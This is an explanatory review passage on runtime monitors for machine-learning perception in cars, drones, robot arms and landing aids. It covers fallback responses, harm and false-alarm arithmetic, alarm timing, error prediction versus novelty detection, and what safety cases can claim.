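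The simplest response to an alarm is to withhold the system's answer. A hospital's image classifier can leave an unfamiliar scan to a radiologist, which causes some delay and takes up the radiologist's time. A landing aid can skip one camera image and rely on its previous position estimate, but that estimate gets worse with each further image it skips. A moving car has no equivalent option, because it has to keep steering or braking even when an alarm flags its camera image.

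Handing control to a person takes time. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second and its driver needs eight seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel. The car would cover 240 metres before the driver took over, so an alarm about something 100 metres ahead would come too late for a handover, but braking at 6 metres per second squared would stop the car in 75 metres. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms make operators distrust a detector.

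Another option is to switch to a simpler controller. Hodge and colleagues describe a design that calculates which states a system could reach in the next few moments and passes control to a safety controller if any of them is dangerous. The simpler controller has to work in the conditions that set off the alarm. If the cause was a dirty camera, a simpler controller that steers by the same camera may fail too. Stopping isn't always safe. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) gives the example of a false alarm that makes a car brake suddenly on a clear highway.

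Only logging the alarm requires neither a fallback nor a quick response, but it gives no protection against the input that caused the alarm. It suits a trial period, when the operator wants to learn the real false alarm rate before giving the detector any control.

For every response except logging, the designer needs to know the longest time the detector could take. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case.

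### When a monitor reduces total harm

Let e be the share of inputs on which the system would make a dangerous error, H the average harm from such an error, and h the average harm from using the fallback. The monitor flags a share d of the errors and a share f of the inputs that the system would have handled correctly. Average harm per input is eH without the monitor and

e(1 − d)H + [ed + (1 − e)f]h

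with it. The monitor therefore reduces harm only if

f < e/(1 − e) × d × (H − h)/h.

Suppose a driving system meets 100,000 situations and would make a dangerous error in 100 of them, each causing 100 units of harm on average. Without a monitor, the total harm is 10,000 units.

| Errors caught | False alarm rate | Harm per fallback | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 1 | 5,059 |
| 60% | 1% | 10 | 14,590 |
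| 60% | 0.1% | 10 | 5,599 |
| 5% | 1% | 1 | 10,504 |
| 60% | 31% | 1 | 35,029 |

A monitor with a mild fallback cuts the harm almost in half. If each fallback causes ten units of harm, perhaps because other cars run into the back of a braking one, the same monitor increases the total by 46%, and it would reduce harm only if its false alarm rate were below 0.54%. The last row uses a detector built on a summer log, which might flag 31% of January inputs. Assuming the car drives as well in snow as in summer, the total harm in that row is more than three times what it would be with no monitor.

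Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, evaluate a monitor with three measures. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful work the system no longer does because of the monitor.

They applied these measures to a simulated car with an automatic braking system. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and most runs also disturbed the camera image, for instance with smoke or sun glare. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible. It caught about three-quarters of the pedestrian detector's errors when scored frame by frame, and wrongly rejected 6.5% of frames. It did much worse when judged by what happened to the car. Collisions occurred in 15% of runs without the monitor,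 and the monitor prevented only half of them while cutting the car's availability by 80%.

The gap arises partly because false alarms accumulate. If each frame independently had a 6.5% chance of raising a false alarm, only about a quarter of runs would get through 20 frames without one. In this simulation, a stopped car also stayed stopped until the end of the run. A car that could set off again would lose less time.

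The same paper tests a drone that has to make an emergency landing. The monitor examines possible landing sites and rejects any that appear to contain a road or building. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when each site was judged separately, but only about a third when the hazard was measured where the drone would land. Rejecting a safe site can leave only worse options, so the monitor sometimes made the drone less safe.

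### Whether the alarm comes in time

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured how long a response can still help. They saved the state of simulated robot arms at regular intervals, returned to each saved state, and let the robot either carry on or follow a recovery script. The script made the robot pause, put down anything it seemed to be holding, and back away.

A fallback that helps in one setting can do harm in another. One control model failed in 66 runs on altered tasks. In 14 of those runs, there was at least one saved moment from which carrying on had an estimated chance of success of at least 50%. With the recovery script, that number rose to 33. But when the researchers added heavy noise to the same model's movements on another set of tasks, the script lowered the number from 51 of 87 failed runs to 41.

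They then calculated whether stopping the robot and starting again was worthwhile, measuring all costs in resets. A typical successful run took time worth 0.1 of a reset. One monitor flagged arms that had stopped moving. It caught 87.9% of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. Stopping a failing run at that point saved about 0.09 resets, while a false alarm cost 1.24, including the new attempt. With 13.7% of runs failing, the break-even false alarm rate was

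0.137/0.863 × 0.879 × 0.09/1.24 = 0.010, or 1%.

The researchers set the monitor's threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, but the actual rate was 7.25%, so using the monitor was worse than never intervening. Even a detector that flagged every failure at the first step would need a false alarm rate below about 3% to do better than never intervening. The tested monitors did well on standard detection and timing measures in 61 of 75 assessments, but none clearly did better than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons.

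These monitors look for signs of failure rather than unfamiliar inputs, but the same arithmetic applies to novelty detectors. The break-even rates are low partly because every failure was a timeout, which wastes a robot's effort but hurts nobody. If the failures had been collisions, catching one would have saved far more, and the operator could have accepted more false alarms. A monitor is also more useful when failures are frequent. In some separate tests with heavy noise, where failures were more common, one monitor did reduce costs.

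*Dual Stress* (2026) reports a better result for a monitor on a simulated vehicle. Braking fully from the moment of the alarm prevented the collision in 82 of 85 scenarios. However, the paper also reports that it has no control test with identical braking at times without an alarm. Braking at almost any moment might have prevented some of those collisions. Other studies do not test a response. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) measures how well a score ranks a robot's runs by risk, and leaves the supervisor and the fallback to future work.

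### Detecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

The snow alarms in the harm calculation were false only under the assumption that the car drives well in snow. If the car also learned to drive from the summer log, many of those alarms could be justified. Guérin and colleagues want monitors to target the model's errors because a model can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones, as the brightened photographs described earlier showed.

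Their main experiment measured how much a perfect novelty detector would help. They treated three image collections as normal and paired each with nine foreign sets: three with new classes, three with changed conditions such as blur, and three with deliberate attacks on the network. With two networks, this made 54 scenarios. They used the known labels to simulate a detector that rejected every foreign image and accepted every normal one, then counted how many of the network's errors it rejected.

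Such a detector should work best on images from new classes, because the network misclassifies all of them. Even so, in most scenarios with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and all the missed errors were on normal images. It missed a larger share under changed conditions and attacks, and it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

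The share of errors that a novelty detector can catch depends heavily on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a network classifies 93.7% of normal images correctly, and a test contains 10,000 normal images and 10,000 from new classes. The network makes 630 errors on the normal images and 10,000 on the others, so a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of all errors. If the test contains only 100 images from new classes, the detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. In a system that rarely receives unfamiliar inputs, most errors may therefore be on normal inputs, which a novelty detector should not flag.

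Guérin and colleagues also found that how the monitors compared depended on what they were supposed to detect. The activation-range monitor caught the largest share of model errors but did not stand out at detecting foreign images.

Their target also affects which examples belong in the normal set. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. Leaving misclassified training images out of a simple activation-range monitor raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of its alarms that were correct. Leaving these images out can exclude rare but acceptable inputs, which earlier sections treated as a mistake, but it makes sense here because an operator would want a warning about a rare road sign that the network misreads.

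A monitor trained to separate failures from successes needs labelled failures, which novelty detection does without. Guérin and colleagues avoided this requirement by building their error-predicting monitor from the network's training data alone, with no examples of failure from operation. They needed correct answers only to remove misclassified training images and to score the results. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, also takes the network's errors as the target.

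After deployment, the correct label for a new input may be unknown, but a novelty detector can still compare the input with the normal set. However, it may flag an input for differences that don't matter. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work normally under a black ceiling, but a detector that compares whole images could flag every room with one. A reasonable compromise is to build the detector from normal data and score it against the model's errors wherever labels exist.

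### Danger theory

Immunologists have had a similar dispute about what the body responds to. *The Danger Theory and Its Application to Artificial Immune Systems* (Aickelin and Cayzer, 2002) summarises the immunologist Matzinger's case against the idea that the body attacks whatever is foreign. The immune system tolerates food and gut bacteria, which are foreign, and attacks some tumours, which are the body's own cells. The body also changes over a lifetime, so a definition of "self" learned early would go out of date.

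Matzinger proposed that the immune system responds to danger, which it detects through distress signals from damaged cells. In this theory, an immune cell activates when it both recognises a molecule and receives a danger signal. If it recognises a molecule without the signal, it dies, which gradually removes cells that react to harmless things. Negative selection still screens immature cells, but foreignness alone does not trigger an attack.

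Aickelin and Cayzer suggested equivalents of the danger signal for computers, including abnormal memory use, programs that terminate abnormally and unexpected changes to files. An unfamiliar connection could then raise an alarm only if one of these signs appeared at about the same time. Suppose 1% of normal connections look unfamiliar, and one of these signs happens to appear near 2% of all normal connections. If the two are independent, the false alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.02%. They may not be independent, because a newly installed program can both make unfamiliar connections and use a lot of memory.

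Aickelin and Cayzer described the theory as still controversial and the exact nature of the danger signal as unclear. They wanted the computer signals to appear after limited infection, early enough to keep damage small. That is realistic for a virus that has altered a few files, but a car's first damage may be a collision, so it would need earlier signs, such as a sudden need to brake hard.

### Combining three monitors for aircraft landing

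Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor together on the network that finds runways in landing images. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain, which covers approaches between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and up to 4° to either side. The second, the image monitor described earlier, then checks properties such as brightness. The third, the box monitor, checks the network's internal features after the network has processed the image.

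The researchers began with 12,212 synthetic training images and removed the 36% outside the domain. They split the rest by runway so near-identical views of one runway could not appear in both the training and validation data. The table gives percentages of all 2,212 test images. Its last column shows how many errors one would expect to catch by rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Errors caught at random |
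|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Position check | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Image check | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Box monitor | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Position check and box monitor | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 5.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the network's errors, but they rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught almost as many errors. Among the images they accepted, the network's error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The monitors caught largely different errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that they complement one another, but only the box monitor did much better than chance by itself.

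In the position check's defence, it enforces the limits within which the designers intended the system to work, and it can do that correctly even if the network succeeds outside them. The study also scored each image separately, whereas a real landing aid receives a stream of images and may be able to lose some without harm.

The image check was more useful on images the researchers had deliberately degraded. In the thickest artificial fog, the network failed on 29.3% of images, and the check caught nearly all of them. But it also rejected most of the images the network had read correctly, leaving about 5% of all images in use. Dario and colleagues consider frequent rejection acceptable in such conditions because they are rare, which is reasonable if the crew has another way to land in fog. They concluded that availability with these monitors was still too low for safety-critical use.

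### What a safety case can claim

Before deploying such a system, its developers may have to present a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as a structured argument, supported by documented evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The developers work out how each component could contribute to a hazard and set safety requirements for that component. Hodge and colleagues want the requirements for a novelty detector to include numbers, such as a minimum detection rate at a given false alarm rate, because developers can't test a vague requirement such as "robust".

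A builder could support a narrow claim, such as that on daylight approaches the monitor flags at least 90% of images from a fogged lens within 0.2 seconds, and that the crew can then safely abandon the landing. The detection rate, the response time and the fallback each need their own evidence. No test could support the claim that the monitor catches everything unfamiliar. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a similarly narrow case involving a stopped car ahead.

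Small tests support only modest claims. The driving monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* caught 29 of 31 failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. If those scenarios were independent, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 3% per scenario at 95% confidence.

Aviation safety targets are much stricter. Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, cite a target for large aircraft of at most one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. If a network alone would cause a catastrophe once in 10,000 hours, a monitor could miss at most one in 100,000 of the dangerous errors to reach that target. To show this by testing, the monitor would have to catch about 300,000 independent errors without a miss. The safety case would therefore also have to rely on other protection,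 such as separate navigation equipment.

Multiplying the failure rates of several layers is valid only if the layers fail independently. A monitor that reads the network's own features does not fail independently of the network. For example, heavy noise disabled the box monitor along with the network.

Hodge and colleagues add that a system may handle an unfamiliar situation safely, but its safety case cannot guarantee this because the argument is based on the intended domain. Error prediction therefore doesn't replace novelty detection, which can alert the operator that the evidence for safety no longer applies, even if the system would have handled the situation safely. The operator should then record the event and review the safety case, which Hodge and colleagues say must remain valid throughout the system's life.

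### Aviation guidance and evidence from service

Hodge and colleagues note that industries vary widely in how they decide whether a system is safe enough. In aviation, Valentin and colleagues read EASA's guidance as naming three things to monitor during operation: the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. They consider the last the least developed and propose a monitor for it.

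One method breaks a runway-finding network's features into 512 components and separates those that respond to the runway from those that reflect the image's style, such as haze or colour. A small classifier uses 34 of the components to predict whether the network has found enough of the runway. If it hasn't, the system discards the network's output. The AUROC was 0.96, but the test set was artificial, so the monitor's value on real approaches is still uncertain.

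*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for setting high-level objectives with little guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into evidence about the learned component. Anyone building a monitor has this problem when they must turn a limit on accidents into a limit on how many images the monitor may miss. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications intended to maintain the current level of safety and eventually allow AI in more areas of aviation. It planned a second proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

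Most of the evidence on responses described here comes from simulations and stored images. To judge a monitor in service, a regulator would need to know how many alarms it raised, how many were false, and what harm the responses caused. A recall notice such as Waymo's provides only part of that record, since it describes incidents that the safeguards failed to prevent. An operator could collect the alarm figures by running the monitor in log-only mode through every season before letting it control anything.
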